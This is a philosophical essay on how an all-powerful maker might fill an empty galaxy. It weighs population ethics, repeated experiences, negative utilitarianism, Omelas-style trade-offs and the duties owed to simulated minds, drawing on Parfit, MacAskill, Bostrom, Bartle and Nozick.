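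This is a reasonable prediction about the future, but a maker with absolute power could prevent the competition, so she has to decide whether to allow it. Suppose she can create a galaxy in which people play difficult games and nobody loses anything that matters, or one in which they must compete for land and some get none. If she would choose the games, artificial purpose is good enough for her, but if she would choose the competition, she thinks real stakes are worth having even though some people will lose. She could also make effort matter in milder ways, such as giving each town a garden that would die if the residents neglected it and resolving not to interfere.

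### Is the list only human?

It is suspicious that the pluralist's galaxy should be so much to our taste. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, a review of Bostrom's book, says that when we ask people about the meaning of life, they look for the best parts of a typical human life, such as love, family and knowledge. Their answers tell us what present-day humans enjoy, and may have little to do with the purpose of all existence. We can state the objection like this:

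1. The main evidence for a plural theory is that we prefer worlds that contain the things on its list.
2. Evolution and upbringing would have led us to prefer those worlds whether or not the things on the list were good in themselves.
3. So our preference is weak evidence that they are good in themselves.

Yudkowsky thinks that human boredom is something evolution happened to produce, and that most possible minds would search for a good activity for a while and then repeat it indefinitely. He guesses that evolved aliens would probably feel something like pleasure and pain, might well share our desire for a steady supply of novelty, and probably wouldn't have a sense of humour. But he doesn't think this is a reason to give up our values. Even wanting the future to contain strange beings with goals we can't understand is a human value that most possible minds wouldn't share.

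He is right that we have to judge worlds by our own standards, because we have no others, but that doesn't mean everything we like belongs on the list. One of his readers suggested that our taste for salt and sugar is an accident of history, and said he would replace it with something more interesting without much hesitation. Our taste for challenge may be the same sort of accident.

A hedonist can't dismiss other goods merely because evolution led us to want them, since evolution also gave us our desire for pleasure. Pearce holds that agony is obviously bad to anyone who feels it, whatever their species, and that no animal could evolve for which pain and pleasure had changed places. This makes pleasure less parochial than golf, but the hedonist still has to argue that the feeling of pleasure reveals its goodness in a way that the experience of love or understanding does not.

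The pluralist's best reply is to describe the goods more abstractly, and then check whether we still care about them in beings who are nothing like us. You wouldn't enjoy living among the clouds of gas, for example, and you could never appreciate their invisible art. If you would still rather create them than an equal number of clouds that felt the same pleasure and made nothing, you value achievement even when it does nothing for you. If you don't think the clouds' lives would be any worse without a sense of humour, you probably shouldn't put humour on the list, however much you would miss it yourself.

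## Number, repetition and suffering: how the value of many minds adds up

Two people can agree about what makes a life good but disagree about how to combine the value of many lives, and so fill their galaxies very differently. Suppose both value pleasure, friendship and knowledge. One creates a few trillion people who have plenty of all three. The other creates as many people as the galaxy will hold, though each has only a little of each good.

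### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Derek Parfit (2004) asks us to compare ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life with a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. If the larger population is big enough, it has more total welfare, so the total view implies that it is better. Parfit calls this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. According to *Population ethics and conflict-of-value imprecision*, Sidgwick had already noticed it in 1874, but Parfit's writings made it widely known.

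The people in Parfit's larger population never suffer, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes". He compares them to a vast heap of bottles that each contain one drop of milk and together contain more milk than anything else. A life could also be barely worth living because its ecstasies only just made up for its agonies. Parfit's drab lives are a better test, because someone who rejects a galaxy of agonized lives may only be objecting to the agony.

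We can restate the choice using the rough figures for what a galaxy could support. You can make 10<sup>36</sup> rich minds, or 10<sup>39</sup> drab ones that each need a thousandth as much computing. If a rich life is worth 100 and a drab one 0.2, the rich galaxy is worth 10<sup>38</sup> and the drab galaxy 2 × 10<sup>38</sup>, so on the total view you should make the drab one.

In practice, someone who accepted the total view probably wouldn't make the galaxy of drab minds. If she could make minds with so few resources, she would make them blissful instead. Parfit also says that, with the world's limited resources, we could not get the greatest total from lives barely worth living. But we can stipulate that drab minds take few resources to make and that blissful ones can't be made with so few. If you would still make the rich galaxy, you reject the total view.

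Ranking worlds by average welfare instead of total welfare would make a single supremely happy mind better than 10<sup>36</sup> minds that were 99 per cent as happy. William MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025), written partly with Fin Moorhouse, describes two other options. Variable-value views combine the total with the average. Critical-level views count only the welfare above some positive level, and subtract any shortfall below it. If the critical level is 10, each drab life counts as 0.2 − 10 = −9.8, which makes the drab galaxy very bad overall.

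Critical-level views have trouble with short lives, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. Suppose the critical level is 10 and one mind enjoys a hundred years of bliss, worth 1 a year. Its life counts as 100 − 10 = 90. If the same bliss is divided among a hundred minds that each last a year, each life counts as 1 − 10 = −9, for a total of −900. The difference might be reasonable for humans, since a person who lives for a century can make plans and remember how they turned out. But hedonium may have no memories or plans, so it is hard to see why the boundaries between its minds should matter.

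### How small steps lead to the drab galaxy

Rejecting the drab galaxy and leaving the theory for later is harder than it sounds, as Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox shows. His example has Europe, Asia and Africa on one side and the Americas on the other, before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. The version below uses two sides of a galaxy that can't communicate, with made-up numbers for welfare.

| World | Near side | Far side |
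|---|---|---|
| A | 1 trillion people at 100 | Nobody |
| A+ | 1 trillion people at 100 | 1 trillion people at 50 |
| B | 1 trillion people at 80 | 1 trillion people at 80 |

1. A+ is not worse than A. It only adds people whose lives are well worth living and who do nobody any harm.
2. B is better than A+. The people who gain get 30 each, the people who lose give up 20 each, and the gains go to those who were worse off.
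3. So B is not worse than A.

We can then repeat these steps from B. We double the population by adding people at half the welfare, then bring everyone to 80 per cent of what the better-off had. After 21 rounds there are about two million times as many people as in A, each with a welfare of less than 1. If every round is acceptable, the drab galaxy is not worse than A.

To stop the argument, you have to reject one of the premises. If you deny that B is better than A+, you seem to care more about a loss to the best-off people than about a larger gain to the worst-off, which Parfit calls an elitist view. If you say that A+ is worse than A, you have to think it would have been better if the people on the far side had never existed, even though they are glad to be alive. You can't avoid the question by saying that worlds with different populations are impossible to compare, because, as Parfit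 says, we would all agree that adding people in hell would make A worse.

Parfit stipulates that the inequality in A+ is natural and not the result of injustice. If you made A+, you would have chosen to give half its people less, so it is better to imagine that A or A+ will come about by chance.

My own guess wouldn't help here, but the difficulty limits what people can establish by rejecting the drab galaxy. Their rejection is evidence against the total view, though the judgements that lead back to the drab galaxy are also evidence, and many people find them just as convincing.

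### One enormous mind

The opposite extreme from a crowd of drab minds is a single mind that gets everything. Nozick also imagined *utility monsters*, who gain far more from any sacrifice than other people lose. He objected that utilitarianism seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Parfit thought this objection was weak, because the monster's life would have to be millions of times as worth living as ours, and nobody can imagine such a life. He thought the drab population was a utility monster we *can* imagine, since we only have to picture one drab life and suppose there are very many.

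*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes several ways in which digital minds could become like the monster. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the term *super-beneficiary*, meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources. Digital minds might need few resources to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. They might also enjoy the same pleasure repeatedly without the boredom and tolerance that dull it for us. Or, like the pebble-lover, they might have preferences that are very easy to satisfy.

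Digital minds could also run thousands of times faster than ours, but running a mind twice as fast takes about twice the hardware, so speed doesn't produce much more life from the same resources. It lets one individual have life that would otherwise have gone to many. Shulman and Bostrom expect each further increase in speed to take more resources as it approaches the limits of technology. So a maker who wanted the greatest total would probably stop speeding up one mind at some point and start another.

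A utility monster is much less frightening in an empty galaxy, where nobody has to be sacrificed to it. Suppose you can create one mind with a welfare of 10<sup>36</sup>, or 10<sup>36</sup> minds with a welfare of 1 each. On the total view, these are equally good. If you prefer the many minds, equality can't be the reason, because there is no inequality in a galaxy with one inhabitant. You may want friendships to exist, or you may doubt that any single life could be that good. To separate these reasons, suppose that the many minds will never meet. If you then have no preference between the two galaxies, you cared about the minds' company rather than their number.

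### Dividing the galaxy

Most people would rather not give a whole galaxy to one kind of life. That preference is a mistake if value rises in proportion to resources, but value might rise more slowly.

Let *x* be the share of the galaxy that goes to bliss, with the rest going to rich lives. Suppose the value of the galaxy is *a*√*x* + *b*√(1 − *x*), where *a* is the value of a galaxy of pure bliss and *b* is the value of a galaxy of only rich lives. The square roots mean that you need four times the resources to get twice the value from either one.

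At the best split, moving a little more of the galaxy to bliss gains exactly as much as it loses:

*a* / (2√*x*) = *b* / (2√(1 − *x*))

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives *x* = *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²). If a galaxy of rich lives is worth twice as much as a galaxy of bliss, then *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and bliss should get one fifth.

| Share given to bliss | Value if it is proportional to resources | Value with square roots |
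|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| One fifth | 1.8 | 2.24 |
| One half | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Bliss gets a share despite being worth less because the first small amount of it adds so much value. Giving bliss a thousandth of the galaxy adds about 0.032 and reduces the value from rich lives by only about 0.001.

Someone who gives a fifth of her galaxy to bliss may not be thinking about square roots, though. Suppose Emma, Farid and Greta all make this choice and create identical galaxies, but hold different views about value. Emma thinks each additional amount of the same thing adds less value. Farid thinks value is proportional to resources, but he isn't sure which theory of the good life is true. Greta cares only about rich lives, but she promised her brother, a hedonist, a fifth of whatever she got.

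Farid's uncertainty alone doesn't explain his choice. Suppose he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that only rich lives have value and a 20 per cent chance that only bliss does, and that on either theory a whole galaxy of the right thing is worth 1. If he gives a share *x* of the galaxy to bliss, its expected value is 0.2*x* + 0.8(1 − *x*), which is highest when bliss gets nothing. He must also want to be sure that the galaxy won't turn out to be worthless, or think that each theory deserves a share in proportion to how likely it is.

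We can tell the three apart by changing their situations. Greta would give bliss nothing if her brother released her from the promise, and Farid would give it nothing if he became certain that only rich lives mattered. Emma would still divide her galaxy in either case. Suppose she learned that a distant galaxy of the same size was already full of bliss. If she cares about how much bliss there is in the universe, she should now maximise √(1 + *x*) + 2√(1 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is zero, so she should add no bliss of her own. If she would still set aside a fifth for bliss, she cares about what *she* adds, whatever exists elsewhere.

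### How small a target the best futures are

In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the Better Futures essays, MacAskill and Moorhouse use this difference to ask how hard it would be to get most of the value the future could have. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best we could feasibly achieve, and they measure value by gambles. If you would prefer a coin flip between the best future and human extinction to the certainty of some other future, you think that other future is worth less than half as much as the best.

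On views that make value proportional to resources, very few possible futures are mostly great. We could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so even a perfect Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. We would also have to use the resources in the right way. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nearly every arrangement of matter to produce far less value per unit of resources than the best one. A hedonist and a pluralist who both held such a view might each regard the other's ideal galaxy as almost worthless.

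The target looks larger if value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a common-sense utopia, limited to our solar system, where a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people live at any time. Perhaps this is already worth more than half of the maximum. But if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe is vast, then our part changes the total only slightly. Over such a small range a curve is almost straight, so in practice value is proportional to resources again. The target stays larger only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes, which is how Emma would think if she ignored the other galaxy.

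Even then, much depends on how we combine good things with bad ones. Suppose we total them separately, and each total has a limit of the same size. If one solar system of happiness takes us more than halfway to the limit on good, then one solar system of misery takes us more than halfway to the limit on bad. A civilisation spread over 10<sup>22</sup> stars could then fail to be mostly great because it devoted one star's worth of resources to something bad.

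If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, we get a different odd result. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out a larger number of happy galaxies, so that the whole is no better than extinction. Adding one happy solar system would then make the whole mostly great.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that on most plausible views the target is narrow. Their case against a limit is stronger than their case for any particular way of hitting the target, since someone who finds both results absurd might conclude that value doesn't work like this at all. They also grant that some views treat certain pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare, and so can't measure value by gambles.

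Averaging the views is a poor way to deal with uncertainty, because it assumes that the best future is worth the same amount on every view. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, you give equal weight to three views, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, 0.8 and 0.0001 of the best future. The average is about 0.53, which suggests that common-sense utopia is mostly great. But around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who averaged in this way would have had to give the view without a limit less than a billionth of its former weight in choices about things of a fixed size. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this absurd, and they are surely right that a theory shouldn't matter less just because more turns out to be at stake.

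The gamble is a useful test for someone with a galaxy. Would you hope for a galaxy of quiet villages, or a coin flip between the best galaxy you can imagine and an empty one? If you would hope for the villages, you think they are at least half as good as the best galaxy.

### A second run of the same mind

If a maker found the most efficient blissful experience, she would presumably run it over and over. Does the second run add anything?

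In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in exactly the same conscious state. According to the thesis he calls Duplication, the brains produce two experiences that feel the same, while according to Unification they both produce a single experience. If Unification is true, a galaxy of identical blissful minds contains no more pleasure than one of them, and the maker could run that one and use the other stars for something else. The machines needn't look alike, since, as Brian Tomasik explains in Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, two brains can be impossible to tell apart from the inside even though an outsider could distinguish them by examining them.

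Bostrom argues for Duplication. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification were true, the copy would add no pain, so making it would not be wrong on that account. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. Unification would then imply that nothing we do can cause any pain or pleasure. Unification would also imply that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

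These are good reasons to reject Unification, and Bostrom found only one philosopher, Zuboff, who had explicitly defended it. Unification would also make trivial details matter enormously to a maker. If she changed the colour of a curtain in one mind's blissful dream, that mind would add a new experience where it had added nothing before.

But Duplication is strange too. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind. Splitting every wire and component lengthwise with a sheet of insulation produces two computers running the same program. He thinks two streams of experience exist as soon as the insulation goes in, because each half could now carry on differently if its inputs changed. So a maker could double the number of blissful experiences in her galaxy by slicing the computers she already had. Bostrom argues that if the insulation is imperfect, there can even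 be a fractional number of experiences. Someone who doubts that slicing a computer makes the world twice as good has a reason to doubt that value depends only on the number of experiences.

You can accept that the second run is a second experience and still think it is worth less. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a future of almost entirely identical lives, each as good as possible, which could lose almost all its value if diversity matters. Anyone who prefers a varied galaxy to an equally happy uniform one may agree. The comparison is clearer if the repeated life is a stranger's, because if a man fills the galaxy with copies of himself, you might be objecting only to his vanity.

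I suspect most people would say that a thousand identical lives of agony are no less bad than a thousand different ones, because nobody's pain is easier to bear when someone else has exactly the same pain. But a happy mind doesn't enjoy itself any less because it has a double, either. So if you discount repeated joy but not repeated pain, you must think that variety makes the world better, even though the repeated lives are just as good for the minds that live them. Moore similarly thought that a whole could be worth more than the sum of its parts.

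### The empty galaxy

Some people would create no minds at all. A *suffering-focused view* gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. The most extreme such view is strict negative utilitarianism, Pearce's view that only getting rid of suffering matters.

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), the philosopher R. N. Smart raised the classic objection to Karl Popper's proposal that we aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use the weapon to reduce suffering. Smart thought using it would obviously be wicked. He admitted that Popper also had principles against tyranny and intolerance, which this "benevolent world-exploder"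 might violate, but he doubted that they could outweigh the prevention of so much suffering.

Smart thought that ordinary utilitarians do better here, because they can count the happiness that the weapon would destroy. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that they have a similar problem. Suppose the world is a paradise without suffering, and someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. Traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, implies that killing and replacing them would be right.

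Utilitarians usually answer that killing everyone would hardly ever have the best results in practice. Knutsson points out that negative utilitarians can say the same. If only humans died, for example, more wild animals might suffer, with nobody left to help them. Utilitarians might also say we should train ourselves never to consider such acts, but their theory would still count the acts as right if they had the best results. Knutsson adds that killing to prevent something terrible, as when we put down an injured animal, seems less objectionable than killing to make room for someone happier.

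He concludes only that the world destruction argument gives us no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to the negative kind. That seems correct as far as killing goes. But the killing makes the argument a poor guide to the ultimate good, since you can think it wrong to kill the people in a paradise without thinking their replacements would make the world worse. If you would have no objection were they all to volunteer freely to make way for the happier beings, then you were objecting to what the killer did to them.

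If the galaxy starts out empty, nobody has to be killed, and the two theories no longer look so similar. Under traditional utilitarianism, you should create the happier beings instead of the slightly less happy ones, which harms nobody and strikes few people as repugnant. Under strict negative utilitarianism, you should leave the galaxy empty if the alternative is a paradise in which one person will have one mild headache. If the paradise would contain no suffering, neither choice is better. Knutsson sets aside the general complaint that negative utilitarianism gives too much weight to suffering, so his comparison doesn't answer this objection.

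His answer is that no experience is ever better than neutral. When he examines his own experiences carefully, he can't find one he would call positive. Even after major accomplishments, he has mainly felt relief. If he is right, the inhabitants of a paradise have only an absence of trouble, which an empty galaxy also has.

Many people would say their own lives refute this. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. They suspect he was exaggerating, but it would be strange to say that about relief. Knutsson replies that he and his opponents may be disagreeing about what to call an experience, and that he isn't sure what more anyone can say. The thought experiment can still help someone who hasn't taken a side. If you would create a galaxy of people who felt what Russell described and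 never suffered, even though nobody needed it, you think some experiences are good and not merely free of anything bad.

Some suffering-focused philosophers try to avoid Smart's conclusion by adding a second value. In *Exit duty generator*, Hayry holds that beings have a basic need to rule themselves as well as a need to avoid suffering, and defers action when the two conflict. This helps protect existing people who don't want to be destroyed. But it gives no reason to fill an empty galaxy, because meeting a need only prevents something bad, and beings who are never created have no needs.

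Negative utilitarians can fairly reply that traditional utilitarianism has unpleasant results in an empty galaxy too. It would favour a galaxy with a trillion tortured minds over one with none, as long as the first contained enough extra bliss. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has new objections to negative utilitarianism that he thinks have no counterparts for the traditional theory. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* argues that they do, and that the counterparts are worse.

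### One tortured mind

In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child, whom the citizens keep locked in a cellar. They all know about the child, and most learn to live with it, but a few leave.

Suppose you can fill your galaxy with 10<sup>36</sup> blissful minds only if you also create one mind that will be in agony for its whole life. Otherwise, the galaxy stays empty. If you refuse, none of the blissful minds will exist, but you will have prevented the agony, whereas the people who walk away from Omelas leave the child in the cellar.

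On the total view, you should make the galaxy. Even if you give suffering much more weight than happiness, one victim barely affects the total. MacAskill roughly estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as good things. At that rate, one victim would cancel out only a handful of minds whose joy was as intense as its pain.

You might refuse because you think it's wrong to create a victim. But some people would still hope for the empty galaxy even if one of the two were going to come about by chance. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius similarly held that no amount of good can make up for certain evils. Someone who holds this view can still say that happiness makes up for ordinary suffering, such as headaches, but not for torture.

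On this view, anyone with less than perfect control would have to leave the galaxy empty. If each of 10<sup>36</sup> minds had only one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of a life of torture, we would expect a million such lives. A maker with absolute power could rule out torture completely, so the view would forbid them only galaxies that could not exist without torture.

A more serious difficulty is to say which evils are so bad that no amount of bliss can make up for them. Suppose one mind is tortured, with a severity of 100. Two victims at 90 seem worse than one at 100, four at 81 seem worse than two at 90, and so on, with each step doubling the number of victims and reducing the severity by a tenth. After 44 steps, there are about 18 trillion victims, each with a severity below 1, say a mild headache. If every step made things worse, then 18 trillion mild headaches are worse than one life of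 torture. And if no amount of bliss can make up for the torture, no amount can make up for the headaches either, although 18 trillion minds are a vanishingly small part of the galaxy.

Someone who agrees with Hedenius has to reject one of the steps. She could say that suffering becomes unbearable at the point where the victim would give up anything to make it stop, and that no number of bearable pains is worse than one unbearable pain. This line is principled, but two pains on either side of it might feel almost the same, and she would have to accept that torturing one mind is worse than torturing trillions slightly less severely. People who hold the total view have to accept that the happiness of strangers can make up for a victim's life of agony. Both conclusions are hard to believe, and it isn't obvious which is worse.

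Part of our reluctance may come from the narrow range of human pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that natural selection favored making our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or sexual encounter matters nearly as much. A maker could create minds whose pleasures were as strong as the worst torments, and perhaps stronger. If we have never felt such pleasures, we may be weighing the victim's agony against pleasures that are much too weak.

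You can also check whether you object to the agony itself or to who has to bear it. Suppose that, instead of creating a separate victim, you could create a galaxy of minds that each had one second of agony and then millions of years of bliss, after which each was glad to have lived. This galaxy would contain vastly more agony than the one with a single victim. If you would hope for it and still hope that the other never existed, you think happiness can outweigh suffering, but only if it goes to the one who suffered.

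## What a maker owes the minds it makes and the people it overrules

According to the *domination objection*, the absolute-power thought experiment encourages us to treat people as material. Someone planning a galaxy can easily start to think like a set designer, placing a few billion scholars in one region and a war in another for contrast, even though the scholars and soldiers would be people who had to live the lives she planned. She may confuse what she would enjoy arranging with what is good. She may also assume that if a world is good, she is entitled to make it.

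### A magnificent history

A maker could simulate a civilisation that lasts three thousand years and contains ten billion people in all. They build cathedrals, discover the laws of their physics and overthrow a cruel empire, and the revolt inspires the best music anyone there ever writes. Ten million of them spend their lives as slaves in the empire's silver mines. One is Tomas, who goes underground at eight and dies at thirty, after a life that was not worth living. Nobody asked him whether he would accept it for the sake of the music. His suffering is harder to justify than that of the child in Omelas, who suffers so that other people can be happy, because its main purpose is to improve a story.

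The maker could have had the story without the suffering. Richard Bartle, who designs online games, argues in *How to Be a God* (2022) that the designer of a simulated world decides whether its inhabitants can suffer. They could know they had a broken bone and seek treatment without feeling distress. They could also appear to be in pain when they weren't.

The maker can imagine a history that looks exactly the same from the outside, but in which the slaves in the mines are puppets that groan and bleed but feel nothing. If she likes it just as much, she wanted a spectacle, and Tomas suffered for nothing. If she thinks the revolt has lost its point, because the rebels are now risking their lives to free nobody, she values real rescue. She still has to decide whether rescue is valuable enough to justify creating slaves to be rescued. Moore thought that compassion could not justify the pain it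 responds to, and it is hard to see why rescue would be different.

The blogger Philosophy Bear lists motives a simulator might have, including wanting worship and regarding the whole universe as a work of art. He also suggests imagining your power growing in stages. First you have a billion dollars, then Superman's abilities, then more power than every government and an AI to advise you, and finally enough computing power to create any world you like. Going through the stages is a good way to notice when you have started to enjoy ruling. If you would spend the billion on malaria nets but use a galaxy to build a splendid empire, you may have stopped thinking of the inhabitants as real people.

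### Is a life worth living enough?

Now suppose that Tomas's life is hard but worth living. Does his maker owe him anything more?

Philosophy Bear imagines someone making this complaint to his simulator. She asks whether he would prefer never to have existed. He says no, but she could have made things so much better. She replies that she is running the simulation to find something out, and perpetual bliss would interfere with that. Her computing budget is limited, and she would lose it if she used it on blissful lives, so he could only have had this life or none. Philosophy Bear thinks there is at least a coherent view of ethics on which this is a good defence.

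Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, discuss a similar excuse they call existential debt. In their example, you build a robot with a humanlike mind for $1,000, and it costs $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, you decide to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot objects, you tell it that it owes you its life and should be grateful for the time it has had. Some people similarly defend eating humanely raised beef by arguing that the steer had a happy life and that the rancher would not have bred it otherwise.

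Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure about the steer, but they reject the excuse for the robot. They compare the robot's case to that of Ana and Vijay, who have a son and raise him happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday they decide they would rather buy a boat, and since they can't easily find anyone else to look after him, they kill him painlessly. They would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. If parents owed their child only a life worth living, he would have no complaint.

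The example shows that you can wrong someone whose life was good on the whole, and whom you would not otherwise have created. It doesn't show that you should have created someone happier instead. If Tomas's maker had left silver out of her world, different people would have met and had children, and Tomas would never have existed. So he can't easily claim that her original plan wronged him. But she could have freed him on any day of his life and he would still have been Tomas, so he can certainly complain that she didn't.

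Schwitzgebel and Garza start from the principle that two beings deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way. Being made of silicon isn't a relevant difference, in their view, so an artificial mind that is psychologically like ours has at least the claims of a human stranger. It has further claims on its maker because she chose to create it and chose many of its features, perhaps including how happy it usually feels. They think someone who runs a simulated world has the obligations of a god, probably including a duty to prevent needless suffering. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, extend the idea to artificial life in general and compare a maker's obligations to those of a pet owner or a parent.

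MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) objects that parents look after their children out of instinct, not because of a philosophical principle. It suggests that if we want people to treat robots as their offspring, we should give the robots expressive faces and only four limbs, since few people worry much about octopuses even though they are clever. This may be true about our feelings, but a father still has to feed his son even if he feels nothing for him.

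The philosopher Mark Murphy makes a deeper objection about God, that creating something is merely a causal relation, not a social one or one between equals. Satta replies that equality may have nothing to do with why parents have special duties to their children. This seems right, because a newborn is hardly its parents' equal in any practical sense.

Much of a maker's duty may come from her control. Suppose she dies and her nephew inherits the machine. He didn't create Tomas, but he is now the only person who can get Tomas out of the mine, and it would be outrageous for him to say that Tomas was his aunt's responsibility.

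### Purposes, budgets and consent

Bartle points out that it takes more work to give simulated people the capacity to suffer than to leave it out, so a maker who includes it should have a reason. She might be running an experiment, or she might want to teach visitors what a Nazi death camp was like, which would be difficult if none of the prisoners suffered. He thinks the most common reason would be realism, because players want to overcome adversity and would not visit a world that had none. Without players, the world and its people would not exist, and on this reasoning "a crummy life is better than no life at all".

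These reasons all involve the interests of people outside the simulation. Merali's *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?* reports a similar example from Anders Sandberg. A government might simulate two health policies, one that makes people healthier on average but leaves a minority suffering horribly, and one that gives everyone the same modest care. This is harmless if nobody in the simulation is conscious. If they are conscious, the government is experimenting on people who never volunteered, and useful results wouldn't be enough to excuse that. A maker with an empty galaxy doesn't have even that excuse, since she has no players, patients or funders to satisfy.

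Bartle suggests that a world's maker might let bad things happen for the inhabitants' own good. Unless bad things happen, he suggests, people can't reflect on right and wrong, so they can't become moral beings. If free will requires being a moral being, then a world with free will must be one where bad things can happen. Bartle sees a weakness in this argument, since people who can reflect on right and wrong may never do it. Even if the argument works, it justifies very little suffering, because children can learn a good deal about right and wrong from a broken promise, without anyone dying in a mine.

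The excuse about the budget fails for a different reason, which is that a small budget can justify creating fewer people but not neglecting the ones the maker creates. Suppose she has the resources for exactly ten billion lives, and the whole history would take one per cent more if the slaves had decent lives. She could give them decent lives by creating about 9.9 billion people instead. The hundred million she left out would never exist, so nobody would be worse off, whereas Tomas does exist and is in the mine. On the total view, the larger population might still make the better world. If so, this is a case where the maker has no right to create the better world.

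Bartle says that most people in modern societies think it is wrong to make someone suffer unless they agree to it or it prevents something worse, and that people who don't exist yet can't agree to anything. So she couldn't get the slaves' permission before making them. Philosophy Bear considers a weaker kind of permission, in which we would have agreed to our lives if someone had explained the reasons for them. But a maker could get this permission for anything by designing people who would say yes.

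Sandberg mentions compensating simulated people afterwards by moving them to a second, pleasant simulation, an idea he admits he stole from religion. It is hard to say which version of a person should go. It seems unfair to send a woman as she was at the end of her life, after Alzheimer's had destroyed her memory, but a younger version might not yet have fallen in love or had her children. Sandberg suggests that perhaps we should resurrect copies of her from every point in her life. Even if this worked, compensating people wouldn't mean they had given permission. If I break your leg and give you ten million pounds, you may be glad on the whole, but I should still have asked first.

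On the strictest view Bartle discusses, creating minds for any purpose of your own exploits them, even if you do it out of love, so you should never switch the simulation on. As he says, this would also make it wrong to have children. Most people don't believe that, so they should probably accept that a maker can sometimes create people without their consent, as long as she looks after them.

### Switching a world off

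In 1999 Sandberg deleted a small neural network from his computer and worried that he had killed something. Bartle asks the same question about switching off a world full of intelligent people, which would cause them no pain but looks a lot like mass murder. Philosophy Bear says the answer depends on whether death harms the person who dies, which Epicurus denied but most people would probably accept on reflection.

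Bartle wonders whether it would help to save a copy of the world before shutting it down. If the maker restarted the world from the copy a thousand years later, the inhabitants would notice nothing, and it is hard to see how the pause could have harmed them. But if she never restarted it, they would have lost the rest of their lives. So a saved copy excuses her only if she is likely to use it. Schwitzgebel and Garza add that the loss may be smaller when someone has duplicates. If one person splits into five and one of the five dies ten minutes later, the death seems less tragic than that of someone unique, because the survivors remember all of that person's life except the last ten minutes.

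A maker with absolute power doesn't have to pay to keep a world running, so she would need another reason to end one whose people wanted to go on living. Boredom with them would not be a good enough reason. In a finite galaxy the energy will eventually run out, but she could account for that when deciding how many people to create.

### Letting people leave

A maker can't ask people for their consent before they exist, but she can ask them later and let them leave if they refuse. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, built an account of the ideal society on this idea. It works like this:

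1. You imagine any world you like, with any people you like in it, and it comes into existence.
2. Everyone in it has the same power. They can stay, or they can imagine a world of their own and move there.
3. If some of them leave, your world continues without them. You can live in what remains or abandon it and imagine another.
4. The process continues until there are *stable* worlds. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they believe would also be stable.

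*Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out that the model assumes people can leave a world or create one without any burden. Nozick also doesn't let you stipulate that the inhabitants will want to stay, since that would make any world stable.

Tomas would soon leave the mine by imagining a world without silver and going there, and the other slaves would do the same. The emperor would then have to dig the silver himself or offer terms that miners would freely accept.

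A numerical example shows how far this limits a ruler. Suppose a king and 99 subjects produce 1,000 units of goods a year, and the king takes 500. Without him, the subjects would produce 950. They now share 500, so they would all do better by imagining the same world without a king. To keep them, he has to leave them at least 950, so he can take no more than the 50 units his presence adds.

Nozick thus asks which terms people would accept if they were all free to leave, instead of which world is best. He thought that people are too different for any one world to suit everyone, so his utopia is a framework in which many communities can exist side by side. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) gives his second reason for the framework, that society is so complicated that nobody is likely to design an ideal pattern for it, even if there is one. A maker who knew everything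 could ignore this second reason, but would still have to deal with the differences between people.

Nozick's framework doesn't tell a maker what to do with an empty galaxy, because she has to decide whom to create before anyone can choose where to live. If she starts with people who love solitude and prayer, they will probably choose monasteries. Hedonium passes Nozick's test trivially, because no mind in it can imagine being anywhere else. Babies and most animals can't use the power to leave either, so someone has to decide what is good for them.

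A stable world may also be miserable. Suppose Hugo is such tiresome company that nobody wants to live with him. Every world he would prefer has other people in it, and he knows they would soon leave. So he stays alone, and his world is stable because he has no lasting alternative. Leaving can also be hard even when travel is free. A woman who hates her town may stay because her daughter loves it.

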